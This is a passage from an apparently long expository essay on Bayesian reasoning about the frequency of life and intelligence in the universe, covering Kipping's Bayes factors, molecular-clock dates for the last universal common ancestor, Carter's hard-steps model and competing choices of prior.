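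Brewer's own likelihood uses the date when life arose, not just an upper limit on it. It peaks at an average wait of about 250 million years, the time Brewer assumes life took to arise, and levels off well above zero beyond about two billion years. With those dates, the observed start is only about six times as probable under the best-fitting wait as under an endlessly long one. Brewer writes that we would have to be "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so" for life to have begun this early if Earth were the only inhabited planet in the universe.

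### Kipping's reply

David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, agrees that any estimate of $\lambda$ depends on the prior. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), he instead calculates how much better the Earth's history fits "fast" abiogenesis, with a typical wait much shorter than the time the Earth's record allows, than "slow" abiogenesis, with a typical wait much longer. The comparison needs no prior on $\lambda$, since each hypothesis corresponds to one of the flat ends of the likelihood. Kipping also gives intelligence its own unknown rate, whereas Spiegel and Turner had fixed the time it takes to evolve at values between 1 and 3.1 billion years.

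Let $T$ be the total time for which the Earth can support complex life, and $t$ the time between the first oceans and the earliest evidence of life. Suppose first that life and intelligence are both slow to arise. Then every pair of waiting times that fits into $T$ is equally probable. On a graph with one waiting time on each axis, those pairs fill a triangle of area $T^2/2$. Life began at some unknown moment between the first oceans and its first trace, so the time it took is uncertain by $t$, and so is the time that intelligence took. The true pair therefore lies in a small square with sides of length $t$. The probability of the Earth's record is the area of the square divided by that of the triangle, or $2t^2/T^2$.

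Now suppose that life is fast and only intelligence is slow. Life begins almost immediately, the wait for intelligence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $T$, and the probability of the record is $t/T$. Dividing this by the probability under slow life gives the Bayes factor:

$$\frac{t/T}{2t^2/T^2} = \frac{T}{2t}$$

The 2 in $T/2t$ comes from the selection effect. Even if life is slow to originate, it is more likely to have started early than late on a planet with observers, because an early start leaves more time for intelligence to evolve. This halves the value of an early start as evidence. If intelligence evolves faster than assumed here, the Bayes factor is higher, so $T/2t$ is a minimum.

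Kipping takes the oceans to be 4.404 billion years old and expects complex life to survive for another 0.9 billion, which makes $T$ 5.304 billion years. The result then depends on what counts as the earliest evidence of life:

| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | $t$ (billion years) | Minimum Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils from Western Australia | 3.465 | 0.939 | 2.8 |
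| Layered structures in Greenland rocks | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Carbon inside zircon crystals | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 |

In the 2020 paper, the microfossils and the zircons gave no more than moderate support for fast abiogenesis. The 2025 paper added the last row, where the Bayes factor is 5.304 divided by 0.408, or 13. By a common convention, a factor above 10 is "strong evidence", and the early start of life had not passed that threshold before. Kipping gives a 68% range of 9.9 to 18.4 for the factor. If complex life can survive for another 1.8 billion years, as a newer estimate suggests, the factor rises to 15. No choice of $T$ brings it below 11. Even if an unknown civilisation had existed in the Cambrian period, 535 million years ago, the factor would still be 10.

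Kipping's ratio of 13 is close to the 15 in Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, where life also took about 0.2 billion years to appear. Spiegel and Turner called their ratio borderline and stressed how much the prior could still affect the conclusion, whereas Kipping called his strong. In 2011 a start within 0.2 billion years was one of several scenarios, but by 2025 Kipping had a measurement to support that date.

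### How old is the last universal common ancestor?

The last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, is the organism from which all living cells descend. Life must be at least as old as LUCA, which was not the first living thing. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) dated LUCA with a molecular clock, a method that uses the number of differences between lineages' genes to estimate when the lineages split. Fossils and chemical traces of known age calibrate the rate at which these differences build up.

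Moody and colleagues used five pairs of genes that formed by duplication before LUCA. Both copies in each pair record the same later splits between species, so each calibration could be used twice. They estimated that LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago, with a 95% range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. They also reconstructed LUCA as a fairly complex cell with about 2,600 proteins and an early immune system, living among other microbes. If so, life must have begun some time before LUCA, and using 4.2 billion years as the age of life would understate Kipping's case.

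Kipping's result is sensitive to this date. The Bayes factor exceeds 10 only if LUCA is older than about 4.14 billion years, and it is 8.4 at 4.09 billion years, the lower end of the 95% range. Moody and colleagues also combine their different analyses into a wider range of 3.94 to 4.52 billion years. The factor is 5.7 at the lower end of that range, and the upper end predates the oceans.

The date itself comes from a Bayesian calculation with its own priors. Moody and colleagues allowed LUCA to be anywhere from about 2.95 billion years old, the age of rocks with chemical signs of oxygen-producing bacteria, to 4.51 billion years old, the age of the Moon-forming impact, which would have sterilised the Earth. Earlier studies had often set a younger maximum age, assuming that a later bombardment, about 3.8 billion years ago, would have killed everything. Moody and colleagues reject that limit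 because the evidence for the bombardment is in doubt.

Specialists have not agreed that LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago. A 2025 review, *DPANN Archaea and CPR Bacteria: insights into early cellular evolution?*, notes that molecular clocks are less reliable because microbial fossils are scarce and the rate of genetic change varies over time. *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems* (2026) used a newer clock, with a uniform prior for LUCA's age between 3.5 and 4.4 billion years. If LUCA lived 3.5 billion years ago, Kipping's factor would be about 3.

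*Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* (2025) gives a reason to suspect that molecular clock dates are too old. Standard methods assume that proteins have always used the same 20 amino acids, but the earliest ones probably used fewer. Each addition would have changed many proteins in a short time, so a clock based on steady change would overestimate how much time had passed. The study tested this on a family of enzymes older than LUCA. When dates were not limited to the age of the Earth, a standard clock put the origin of the enzymes at least three billion years before the Earth formed.

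That is good evidence that these clocks can fail badly in the deep past, but the study does not give a better date for LUCA, whose age it took from Moody and colleagues. Its proposed correction moved the estimated date of the enzymes' origin by only a few per cent, and for some amino acids it moved the date in the wrong direction. Several of the study's control tests also failed.

Evidence from rocks is not a firm alternative. In 2020, Kipping described the source of the carbon in the zircons as controversial. *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* (2025) notes that layered structures in very old rocks, like those from Greenland, could have formed without life. Kipping describes the Australian microfossils as undisputed, but they support a factor of only 2.8.

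### What a Bayes factor of 13 leaves open

Even with a secure date, the calculation assumes that life was equally likely to begin at any time in the Earth's habitable history. Kipping's checks vary the lifespan of the biosphere and the date of the first civilisation, but keep the rate at which life starts constant. Lineweaver and Davis had already warned that the heat and chemical imbalances produced by giant impacts may have helped life to start, in which case it had to start while the impacts lasted or not at all. If the right conditions existed only for the first 400 million years after the oceans formed, about half of all slow origins would fall within the first 204 million years, and the Bayes factor would drop from 13 to about 2. Geologists can't yet rule this out because no record remains of the environment in which life emerged, as Westall (2025) notes in *What the earliest evidence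 for life tells us*.

The Bayes factor also compares two extremes, while most of the disagreement about life concerns other comparisons. In Kipping's model with slow intelligence, $\lambda = 1$ means an average wait of a billion years for life to arise, which is neither fast nor slow by Kipping's definitions. The evidence favours fast abiogenesis over this rate by only 4.4 to 1, yet at this rate life would arise on more than 99% of planets that stayed habitable for as long as the Earth. At $\lambda = 0.01$, where life would arise on about 5% of them, the ratio is 12.8. At $\lambda = 10^{-22}$, where the Earth might have the only life in the observable universe, it is 13.0. The early start therefore barely helps to decide whether life arises on one suitable planet in 20 or on only one in the observable universe. Kipping defends the use of extremes with an "objective" prior on which life is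 either very common or very rare, but that prior needs its own justification.

The Bayes factor of 13 must still be multiplied by the prior odds to get the final odds. Kipping's 2020 paper states that the Bayes factor equals the final odds only if both hypotheses were equally plausible beforehand. For a person who starts at even odds, the probability of fast abiogenesis rises to 13/14, or 93%. A chemist who thinks the first self-copying molecule required an extraordinary accident might start at 1 to 1,000 and end at 13 to 1,000, a probability of about 1.3%. Using the Greenland rocks instead of LUCA would change these probabilities to 79% and 0.4%, so the dispute over dates matters much less than the difference between the two starting points. The prior odds must also exclude the evidence of the early start itself, which is difficult because everyone with an opinion on the subject already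 knows about it.

Older traces of life would strengthen the case for fast abiogenesis only up to a point. If geologists found traces of life from ten million years after the first oceans, the Bayes factor would be about 265, and the sceptical chemist would still give fast abiogenesis a probability of only 21%. It would be hard to narrow that gap much further, because the date of the oceans is uncertain by eight million years. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, add that an earlier start can only raise the lower limit on $\lambda$, not supply an upper one. Evidence of a second, independent origin of life, for instance on Mars, would be much more powerful, since our existence did not require it.

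Finally, $\lambda$ applies only to planets that share whatever conditions allowed life to begin here, and nobody knows how many do. Kipping acknowledges this limit, as did Lineweaver and Davis, who warned that if the chemistry of life is extremely sensitive to some peculiarity of the early Earth, the only planets with the same chance of life might be near-copies of it. If only one habitable planet in a million had the necessary conditions, a galaxy with ten billion habitable planets would have only about 10,000 with life, even if life began quickly on every planet that had those conditions.

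## How likely is intelligence once life exists?

If planets with life rarely produce technological civilisations, we could detect none even in a galaxy full of life. The Drake equation covers this step with two factors, $f_i$ for intelligence and $f_c$ for detectable technology.

### Convergence and contingency

Evolution often reaches the same solution more than once. Eyes have evolved scores of times in separate lineages, and several unrelated groups of animals use tools. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues from such convergence that something like human intelligence was bound to evolve. Yet he is not optimistic about intelligence elsewhere in the Galaxy, as the subtitle of his 2003 book, *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, suggests. Lacki cites the book on both sides of the debate, for convergence and for the difficulty of getting life started.

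Other biologists stress contingency, the dependence of each outcome on a long series of accidents. George Gaylord Simpson argued in 1964 that evolution has no tendency towards intelligence, so nothing like a human would appear twice. Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the "tape of life" were replayed from the beginning, the chance of anything like human intelligence evolving would be vanishingly small.

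In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), Mayr, a biologist, estimated that as many as 50 billion species have lived on Earth, of which only one became intelligent enough to found a civilisation. Sagan, an astronomer, replied that a search for signals needs only a "functional equivalent" of humans, meaning any creature that can build a radio telescope. Each path to such a creature may be improbable, but there may be a great many paths.

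Sagan also objected that Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion applies to other planets only if the Earth is a fair sample. If it is, he argued, other planets should also have billions of species, and at least one of those species should develop technology well within the lifetime of its star.

A short calculation supports Sagan here. Let $m$ be the average number of species per living planet that become highly intelligent by the Earth's present age. If each species has a chance of one in 50 billion, and a planet has 50 billion species, $m$ is 1 and about 63% of living planets produce at least one intelligent species. We could only find ourselves on a planet that has at least one, so the likelihood of our being alone on ours is the chance of exactly one given at least one:

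$$\frac{m}{e^m-1}$$

Suppose intelligence evolves independently an average of $m$ times on a planet with life, following a Poisson distribution. If it evolves at least once, the probability that it evolves exactly once is 0.0005 if $m$ is 10, 0.58 if $m$ is 1, and almost 1 if $m$ is tiny. Our uniqueness on Earth is therefore good evidence that intelligence does not evolve repeatedly on a typical planet with life. But it favours an $m$ of $10^{-20}$ over an $m$ of 1 by only 1.7 to 1.

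The evidence against a large $m$ is weaker if the first intelligent species prevents others from following. Sagan made this point about technology in reply to Mayr, who had counted at least 20 human civilisations, only one of which developed radio. Sagan said that Europeans had destroyed the Aztecs, who might eventually have built radio telescopes.

### Carter's timescale argument

The physicist Brandon Carter looked for evidence in how long intelligence took to evolve. The argument of Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, has six steps:

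1. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and the Sun burns steadily for about 10 billion. These times agree to within a factor of roughly two.
2. They have unrelated causes. Evolution is slow because living things are complex, and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak.
3. The typical time that evolution would need, if it had no deadline, could be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, about the same, or much longer.
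4. It is unlikely to be about the same, since that would be a coincidence between unrelated quantities.
5. It is unlikely to be much shorter, since we would then have appeared much earlier, and it is hard to think of a reason for the delay.
6. It is therefore probably much longer. Most living planets never produce a civilisation, and the rare exceptions do so before their star fails, most often after a time comparable with the star's lifetime.

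Lacki points out that in the fourth step, Carter in effect uses a log-uniform prior on the evolutionary timescale. On a logarithmic scale, "about the same" covers only one or two orders of magnitude, while "much longer" can cover any number.

To see how much work this prior does, suppose that intelligence depends on one chance event with an average wait of $\tau$ billion years, that the window is 10 billion years, and that we arrived after 4 billion. Allowing for the fact that we had to arrive within the window, the likelihood is proportional to

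$$\frac{e^{-4/\tau}}{\tau\,(1-e^{-10/\tau})}$$

An average wait of 100 million years makes our late arrival practically impossible. With an average wait of one billion years, our arrival time is 0.18 times as probable as with an endless wait. Beyond about 4 billion years, lengthening the wait barely changes that probability. In the debate with Mayr, Sagan guessed that a planet has about an even chance of producing a technical civilisation by the age of five billion years, which corresponds to an average wait of about 7 billion. Under that guess, our arrival time is only slightly more probable than with an endless wait, by a factor of 1.06.

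Carter called the argument "rather strong evidence" that the typical time for intelligence to evolve, $\tau$, is much longer than the Sun's lifetime. But the timing is strong evidence only against a $\tau$ much shorter than that lifetime, so the choice between Sagan's timescale and Carter's depends almost entirely on the upper limit of the prior. The table uses a log-uniform prior on $\tau$. If $\tau$ is above 100 billion years, fewer than 10% of living planets produce a civilisation in time.

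| Longest average wait the prior allows | Chance that the wait exceeds 100 billion years, given the timing |
|---|---|
| $10^{12}$ years | 35% |
| $10^{19}$ years | 81% |
| $10^{109}$ years | 98% |

Other critics reject Carter's second step. Lacki describes a proposal by the astrophysicist Mario Livio that complex life had to wait for an ozone layer, which forms at a rate that depends on the star's light. If so, the two timescales are connected. Ćirković and colleagues suggested that gamma-ray bursts and similar catastrophes could delay intelligence for billions of years even if it normally evolves quickly. Such delays would supply the reason missing from the fifth step.

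### How hard steps space themselves out

Carter also proposed that evolution had to pass through several "hard steps", each unlikely to happen within the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row when there is time for only a dozen throws.

Suppose two hard steps must happen in order within 6 billion years, and each has an average wait of a trillion years. Nearly all planets fail. On the few that succeed, every pair of dates in the right order is about equally probable, because the chance of each step hardly changes over such a relatively short window. The two dates therefore behave like two points placed at random on a line, which on average divide it into three equal parts. In general, if $n$ hard steps all succeed within a window $W$, the average date of step number $r$ is

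$$\frac{r}{n+1} \times W$$

For a window of 6 billion years, this gives:

| Hard steps | Average dates (billion years after the start) | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |

The habitable time left after intelligence appears therefore suggests how many hard steps there were. In 1983 Carter expected the Earth to stay habitable for about another 5 billion years, which allowed only one or two. Later climate models cut that estimate to about one billion, because the Sun is slowly growing brighter. Carter then raised the number of hard steps to five, or six if life began on Mars.

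This is weak evidence about the number of steps and no evidence about how hard they were. If five-sixths of the window has passed, five steps fit that timing only 2.4 times better than one, and 1.5 times better than twelve. As for difficulty, suppose each of five steps has a 1% chance of happening within the window. The chance that all five happen in the right order is about one in a trillion, so ten billion living planets would probably produce no civilisation. If each step instead has a one-in-a-million chance, the combined chance falls to about $10^{-32}$, but the average dates of the steps, on planets where all five happen, are the same.

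The fossil record seems to show the predicted spacing, but researchers already knew the dates when they chose the candidate steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates: life itself, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei), animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three. Carter, for instance, used the dates to decide how many steps to count. He assigned two steps each to the two longest eons of Earth's history because one each would have made the spacing too uneven.

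### Estimating the difficulty of the steps

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, reversed Carter's method. They fixed the number of steps and used the dates to estimate the average wait for each. Their prior on each wait was log-uniform, from the time a bacterium takes to divide (about $10^{-14}$ billion years, or five minutes) to $10^{10}$ billion years. The table shows the probability that an Earth-like planet's chance of completing all the steps in time exceeds a given threshold.

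| Steps in the model | Chance above 1%: before the evidence, and after | Chance above one in a trillion: before, and after |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42%, 2.6% | 66%, 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27%, 0.2% | 51%, 6% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18%, 0.03% | 39%, 1.4% |

Much of the fall comes from discarding waits that hardly anyone believed in, so the evidence has less effect than it appears to. The prior covers 24 orders of magnitude, of which 14 are waits of less than a billion years. The dates rule out most of those. They cannot distinguish a wait of a trillion years from one of $10^{19}$ years, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that only the prior determines how much weight such long waits receive.

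They therefore calculated how far the prior's upper limit on the average wait for each step would have to fall to reverse their conclusion. For an even chance that more than 10% of Earth-like planets produce intelligence, the limit would have to fall to 16 billion years in the two-step model, 6 billion in the three-step model or 4 billion in the four-step model. Even a 10% chance of that outcome would require a limit of 40 billion years in the three-step model.

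Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such limits unrealistically low. Like Lacki, they note that a step requiring many separate accidents could be extraordinarily rare, and they use protein folding as an example. A chain of 300 units has more than $10^{285}$ possible shapes, so a blind search for the right one would take far longer than the age of the universe. Yet real proteins fold within seconds, because evolution has selected sequences that fold reliably. Nothing comparable guided chemistry before life began, so the analogy fits the origin of life better than it fits intelligence, which evolved under natural selection. Researchers disagree about whether selection built human language gradually or whether language depended on a lucky combination of mutations. A biologist persuaded by Conway Morris has a reason to set a low limit for the step to intelligence.

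The hard-steps model also predicts that planets orbiting red dwarfs are poorly suited to complex life. Red dwarf stars can last a trillion years, about 200 times as long as the Earth's habitable window. If $n$ hard steps are needed, a planet that stayed habitable for that long would be about $200^n$ times as likely to produce observers, or 40,000 times for two steps. We would then expect to find ourselves orbiting a red dwarf rather than the Sun. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that something must make such planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life than the Earth. Finding that they are well suited to it would be strong evidence against the model.

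### Did the environment set the pace?

Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. Proponents of the model treat a step as improbable because it seems to have happened only once, but there are other explanations. The evidence of other origins may have disappeared. An amoeba called *Paulinella*, for example, acquired photosynthetic organelles about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know it had happened. Alternatively, the first lineage to take a step may have kept others from following by occupying the niche or changing the environment, as modern humans may have done to the Neanderthals.

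In response to Carter's fifth step, Mills and colleagues argue that a shortage of oxygen delayed our arrival. The atmosphere had almost none for the first half of the Earth's history, which ruled out animals. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53% of the present level, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only the last 400 million years or so. If the delay depends on a planet's chemistry, intelligence might evolve quickly once conditions allow it. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have falsified that model.

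The oxygen argument removes evidence that intelligence is rare but adds little evidence that it isn't. Suppose the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years. In the one-event model, our arrival date favours an average wait of 400 million years over an endless one by only 1.3 to 1. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran a similar test, in which land vertebrates and then intelligence could evolve only after oxygen had risen. More than 60% of the probability still fell on rates that give intelligence less than one chance in a trillion.

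The proposal also depends on oxygen being likely to build up on other planets. Mills and colleagues argue that its rise was only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved, but they accept that if it was a fluke, there would still be hard steps, though geological ones. Carter had already suggested that the rise of oxygen was a product of the hard steps themselves. And if the timing of intelligence did depend on oxygen, there is still a version of Carter's coincidence to explain, because oxygen then took almost as long to build up as the Sun keeps Earth habitable.

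### Kipping's 3 to 2

Kipping reached a much milder conclusion from the same late arrival of intelligence. His 2020 analysis, which found evidence for fast abiogenesis, also estimated the rate at which intelligence evolves. Intelligence took billions of years to evolve on Earth, which rules out very fast rates. Kipping then compared the hypothesis that intelligence typically takes far longer than it did here with the average over all possible rates. The Bayes factor favoured the slow hypothesis by between 1.4 and 1.6, depending on the prior and the date of the earliest life. He summarises this as odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if the Earth's history were rerun.

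The contrast with Snyder-Beattie and colleagues comes mostly from the priors. Kipping put his prior on the *fraction* of reruns that would produce intelligence. His preferred version favours fractions near 0 and 1, but it gives only a 6% probability to fractions below 1%, which the evidence raises to about 10%. In the two-step model of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, the evidence raises the probability that the combined chance is below 1% from 58% to 97%. Their prior also gives a 34% probability to chances below one in a trillion, while Kipping's gives them less than one in a million.

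## Is there a neutral prior that everyone should accept?

Kipping and Snyder-Beattie's team each wanted a prior that expresses ignorance, but they chose very different ones. If one prior were correct for anyone who knows nothing about a question, at least one of these choices would be wrong. Physicists, statisticians and astronomers have proposed several candidates for such a prior.

### Why indifference fails for continuous quantities

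The oldest proposal is the *principle of indifference*, the rule that a person with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should give them all the same probability. A contestant who knows only that a prize is behind one of three doors should give each door a probability of 1/3. These probabilities describe what the contestant knows rather than how the prize was placed. As Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) note in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, the contestant can therefore use them without believing that anyone chose the door at random.

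The principle can give conflicting answers for continuous quantities, because people with the same information can apply it to different descriptions of the same quantity. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the example of a factory that makes cubes with edges up to 2 centimetres long. Someone who is indifferent between edge lengths will say the probability that the next cube has an edge shorter than 1 centimetre is 1/2. But the cubes' faces have areas of up to 4 square centimetres, and the small cubes have faces under 1 square centimetre, so someone who is indifferent between areas will answer 1/4. Someone who is indifferent between volumes will answer 1/8, because the volumes go up to 8 cubic centimetres and the small cubes have volumes under 1 cubic centimetre.

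A prior that is flat in a rate is not flat in the rate's logarithm or in the corresponding waiting time, just as a prior that is flat in the edge length of a cube is not flat in its area or volume. This is why Spiegel and Turner's three diffuse priors led to such different conclusions about the origin of life.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that this problem had a solution. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, insisted that people with the same information should assign the same prior, whatever their personalities. His method was to look for changes that would leave the problem the same, and to require that they leave the prior the same too. Suppose we know so little about the size of the cubes that switching from centimetres to inches would make no difference to the problem. The prior density $g$ must then satisfy

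$$g(x) = a\,g(ax)$$

for every conversion factor $a$. The solution is $g(x) \propto 1/x$, which is the log-uniform prior.

This removes the contradiction between the three answers. If the smallest cubes have edges of 0.2 centimetres, a log-uniform prior gives a 70% probability of a small cube, whether we apply it to edges, areas or volumes. But Jaynes's argument determines only the shape of the prior, not its range, so we had to invent the 0.2. With a minimum of 0.02 centimetres the probability is 85%, and with no minimum the probabilities cannot add up to 1.

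### The log-uniform prior

Let $p$ be the chance that a habitable planet produces a civilisation. A log-uniform prior with a minimum of $p_{\min}$ has the density

$$\frac{1}{p\,\ln(1/p_{\min})}$$

Tegmark's argument uses this prior, and so do some observers. A search with the Chinese radio telescope FAST, *Dual-Backend Multibeam Position Switching Targeted SETI Observations toward Nearby Active Planet-Hosting Systems* (2025), adopted a log-uniform prior "to reflect a state of prior ignorance". After observing seven targets, the team concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of such stars have a transmitter above a certain power. Yet if 20% of them had one, the chance of finding none among seven targets would be at least 21%. Much of the limit's strength must therefore come from the prior.

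Tegmark's conclusion depends on $p_{\min}$, so Lacki asked whether physics could determine its value. The observable universe has at most about $e^{3 \times 10^{122}}$ possible configurations, which suggests a $p_{\min}$ of roughly $10^{-10^{122}}$. But with that value, the prior probability that any other civilisation exists in the observable universe is less than $10^{-120}$.

A person with such a prior would be almost impossible to persuade. Lacki illustrates this with a slightly less extreme minimum, $10^{-10^{100}}$, and a survey of ten billion planets that reports one civilisation. If an error would produce this report with probability $\varepsilon$, the Bayes factor in favour of a real detection is at most $1/\varepsilon$. Even if $\varepsilon$ is one in ten billion, which would be extraordinarily low for a real survey, the report raises the odds of a real detection only from about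 $10^{-100}$ to about $10^{-90}$. The person would conclude that the report was a mistake, a fraud or a hallucination.

The problem is the prior's range, not its logarithmic scale. Someone whose prior has a lower limit of $10^{-100}$ starts with a 21% probability that others exist in the observable universe, and ordinary good evidence could change their mind. But nobody has a strong argument for that limit, and the one set by physics is far too low to be useful.

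### Lacki's "log log" prior

Lacki instead proposes a prior that expresses ignorance about a different quantity. Suppose intelligence requires $N$ independent conditions, each with an even chance of being met, so that $p = 2^{-N}$. Optimists think $N$ is small, while pessimists think it runs into the thousands. If we do not know the order of magnitude of $N$, we can use a log-uniform prior for $N$ instead of $p$. The range from 10 to 100 conditions then gets the same probability as the range from 1,000 to 10,000.

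Since $N$ is proportional to the logarithm of $1/p$, this prior is flat in the logarithm of a logarithm, and Lacki calls it the "log log" prior. To keep it finite when $p$ is close to 1, he spreads the probability evenly over

$$\Pi = \ln(1-\ln p)$$

This runs from 0, when $p$ is 1, up to $\ln(1+S)$, where $e^{-S}$ is the smallest value of $p$ that the prior allows. If the observable universe contains $n$ rocky planets, others probably exist when $p$ is above $1/n$. The prior probability that they exist is therefore about

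$$\frac{\ln(1+\ln n)}{\ln(1+S)}$$

Lacki's text misidentifies this formula as the probability that we are alone, but his table of results uses it correctly. He takes $n$ to be $4.9 \times 10^{20}$ and estimates $S$ from the number of ways of arranging whatever has to be right for intelligence to evolve. His preferred estimate uses the number of possible genome sequences, which makes $S$ about four billion and the formula's result 18%. The last column of the table gives the results for a log-uniform prior on $p$ with the same minimum.

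| What might have to be right | $S$ | Chance of others, log log prior | Chance of others, log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the observable universe | $2.9 \times 10^{122}$ | 1.4% | $2 \times 10^{-121}$ |
| The state of one organism | $10^{29}$ | 5.8% | $5 \times 10^{-28}$ |
| A genome | $4 \times 10^{9}$ | 18% | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| The shapes of proteins | $1.5 \times 10^{5}$ | 33% | 0.03% |

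The log log result can reach 47% if intelligence can start in many more places than one per planet. Between the top and bottom rows, $S$ changes by 117 orders of magnitude, but the log log result changes only by a factor of 24, so the choice of a minimum matters much less.

A person with the log log prior can also learn from evidence. In the example of the survey with one reported civilisation, Lacki's formula implies that they would be about 95% sure the detection was real if the error rate was one in 100,000, and about 15% sure if it was one in 1,000. If astronomers could rule out every $p$ above $10^{-10}$, the 18% would fall to about 4%.

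However, the case for this prior rests on a model of how intelligence arises. Someone who thinks that natural selection makes each step easier once the previous ones have happened could reject the assumption that the conditions are independent and have even odds. It is also unclear why we should stop at two logarithms. A person who is unsure even of the order of magnitude of $\log N$ could spread the probability evenly over $\ln(1+\Pi)$. With the genome limit, the chance of others would then be about 50%. For the same $n$ and $S$, one, two and three logarithms therefore give chances of one in a hundred million, 18% and 50%.

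### Jaynes's beakers and Haldane's prior

The log-uniform and log log priors were designed for a chance that might be extremely small. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested a prior for a fraction $f$ that treats values near 0 and values near 1 alike:

$$P(f) \propto \frac{1}{f(1-f)}$$

The usual justification comes from a thought experiment by Jaynes, which Kipping and Lewis (2024) apply to astrobiology in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* A chemist has a jar of an unknown compound and a long row of beakers of water, and wants to know what fraction of the beakers it will dissolve in. The chemist should expect nearly all or almost none. For the compound to dissolve in about half, its threshold for dissolving would have to lie within the tiny range of temperatures and pressures along the bench, which would be a remarkable coincidence. By the same reasoning, we should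 expect life to originate on nearly all Earth-like planets or on hardly any.

Haldane's prior is flat in the logarithm of the odds, $f/(1-f)$. It gives as much probability to odds between 1:1,000 and 1:100 as to odds between 1:10 and 1:1. Its total is infinite unless we set limits at both ends, whereas the log-uniform prior needs only a lower limit.

One consequence is that the answer depends heavily on the first result. If one beaker is tested and the compound dissolves, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by $f$, leaving $1/(1-f)$, which puts nearly all the probability close to $f=1$. Jaynes thought this reasonable for a chemist, who can learn a great deal from a single beaker. Kipping and Lewis argue that we can't treat the Earth as our first beaker because of the selection effect.

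Haldane's prior gives equal weight to a lonely universe and a crowded one only if its two limits are equally far from even odds on a logarithmic scale. If the odds can range from $10^{-30}$ to $10^3$, the prior gives a 91% probability to odds below even. The beaker example doesn't justify either limit.

### Do optimists need fine-tuning?

Kipping and Lewis connect Haldane's prior to the Drake equation through a model of births and deaths. They imagine a fixed number of "seats", such as planets or stars, each of which can hold one civilisation. New civilisations appear in each empty seat at a rate $b$, and those in occupied seats die out at a rate $d$. If a fraction $F$ of the seats is occupied, births and deaths balance when

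$$(1-F)\,b = F\,d$$

With $x = b/d$, the ratio of the birth rate to the death rate, this becomes

$$F = \frac{x}{1+x}$$

In their simulation of 1,000 seats with $b=3$ and $d=0.2$, $x$ is 15 and the population settles at around 937. The limit on seats also fixes a flaw in the Drake equation, which gives more civilisations than stars if $L$ is large enough.

The occupied fraction $F$ follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $x$ on a logarithmic scale. It is 0.1% when $x$ is 0.001, 50% when $x$ is 1 and 99.9% when $x$ is 1,000. Rearranging the formula gives $x = F/(1-F)$, so $x$ is the odds that a seat is occupied. A log-uniform prior on $x$ is therefore flat in the log odds, which makes it Haldane's prior on $F$. Kipping and Lewis give $x$ a minimum and a maximum, so the prior's total is finite.

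Kipping and Lewis then argue that $F$ cannot be close to 1, because we see no other civilisations and the Earth itself had none for most of its history. But typical searches cover 1,000 to 10,000 stars, so a search is likely to succeed only if $F$ is well above one in 10,000. An optimist therefore needs $x$ to be between about $10^{-4}$ and 1. Since $x$ has no known lower limit and could be smaller than $10^{-30}$, they conclude that optimism requires fine-tuning.

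The share of the prior within that corridor depends on where the prior is cut off. The table uses a log-uniform prior on $x$ with a maximum of 1, because Kipping and Lewis have excluded larger values.

| Smallest $x$ allowed | Chance that $x$ is above $10^{-4}$ (a survey of 10,000 stars) | Chance that $x$ is above $10^{-11}$ (every star in the Galaxy) |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-12}$ | 33% | 92% |
| $10^{-30}$ | 13% | 37% |
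| $10^{-100}$ | 4% | 11% |

The fine-tuning argument is thus a version of Tegmark's and also lacks a lower bound. The corridor is narrow only on a scale that extends very far down, so calling it "fine-tuned" misleadingly suggests that the optimist has made an extra assumption. The range from $10^{-11}$ to 1 takes up 15% of Lacki's log log scale with the genome limit, but less than a hundred-millionth of a log-uniform scale with the same limit.

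Kipping and Lewis accept that a firm lower limit on $x$ would make optimism defensible, but doubt that anything short of a detection could provide one. They argue that our own existence doesn't set a limit, because the universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe. Baak and Snoek, by contrast, treat humanity as a data point and conclude with 95% confidence that the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is above 0.051. With $2 \times 10^{22}$ stars, that is about one per $4 \times 10^{23}$ stars. If this were the minimum for $x$, the two figures in each row of the table would be 17% and 47%, which hardly counts as fine-tuning.

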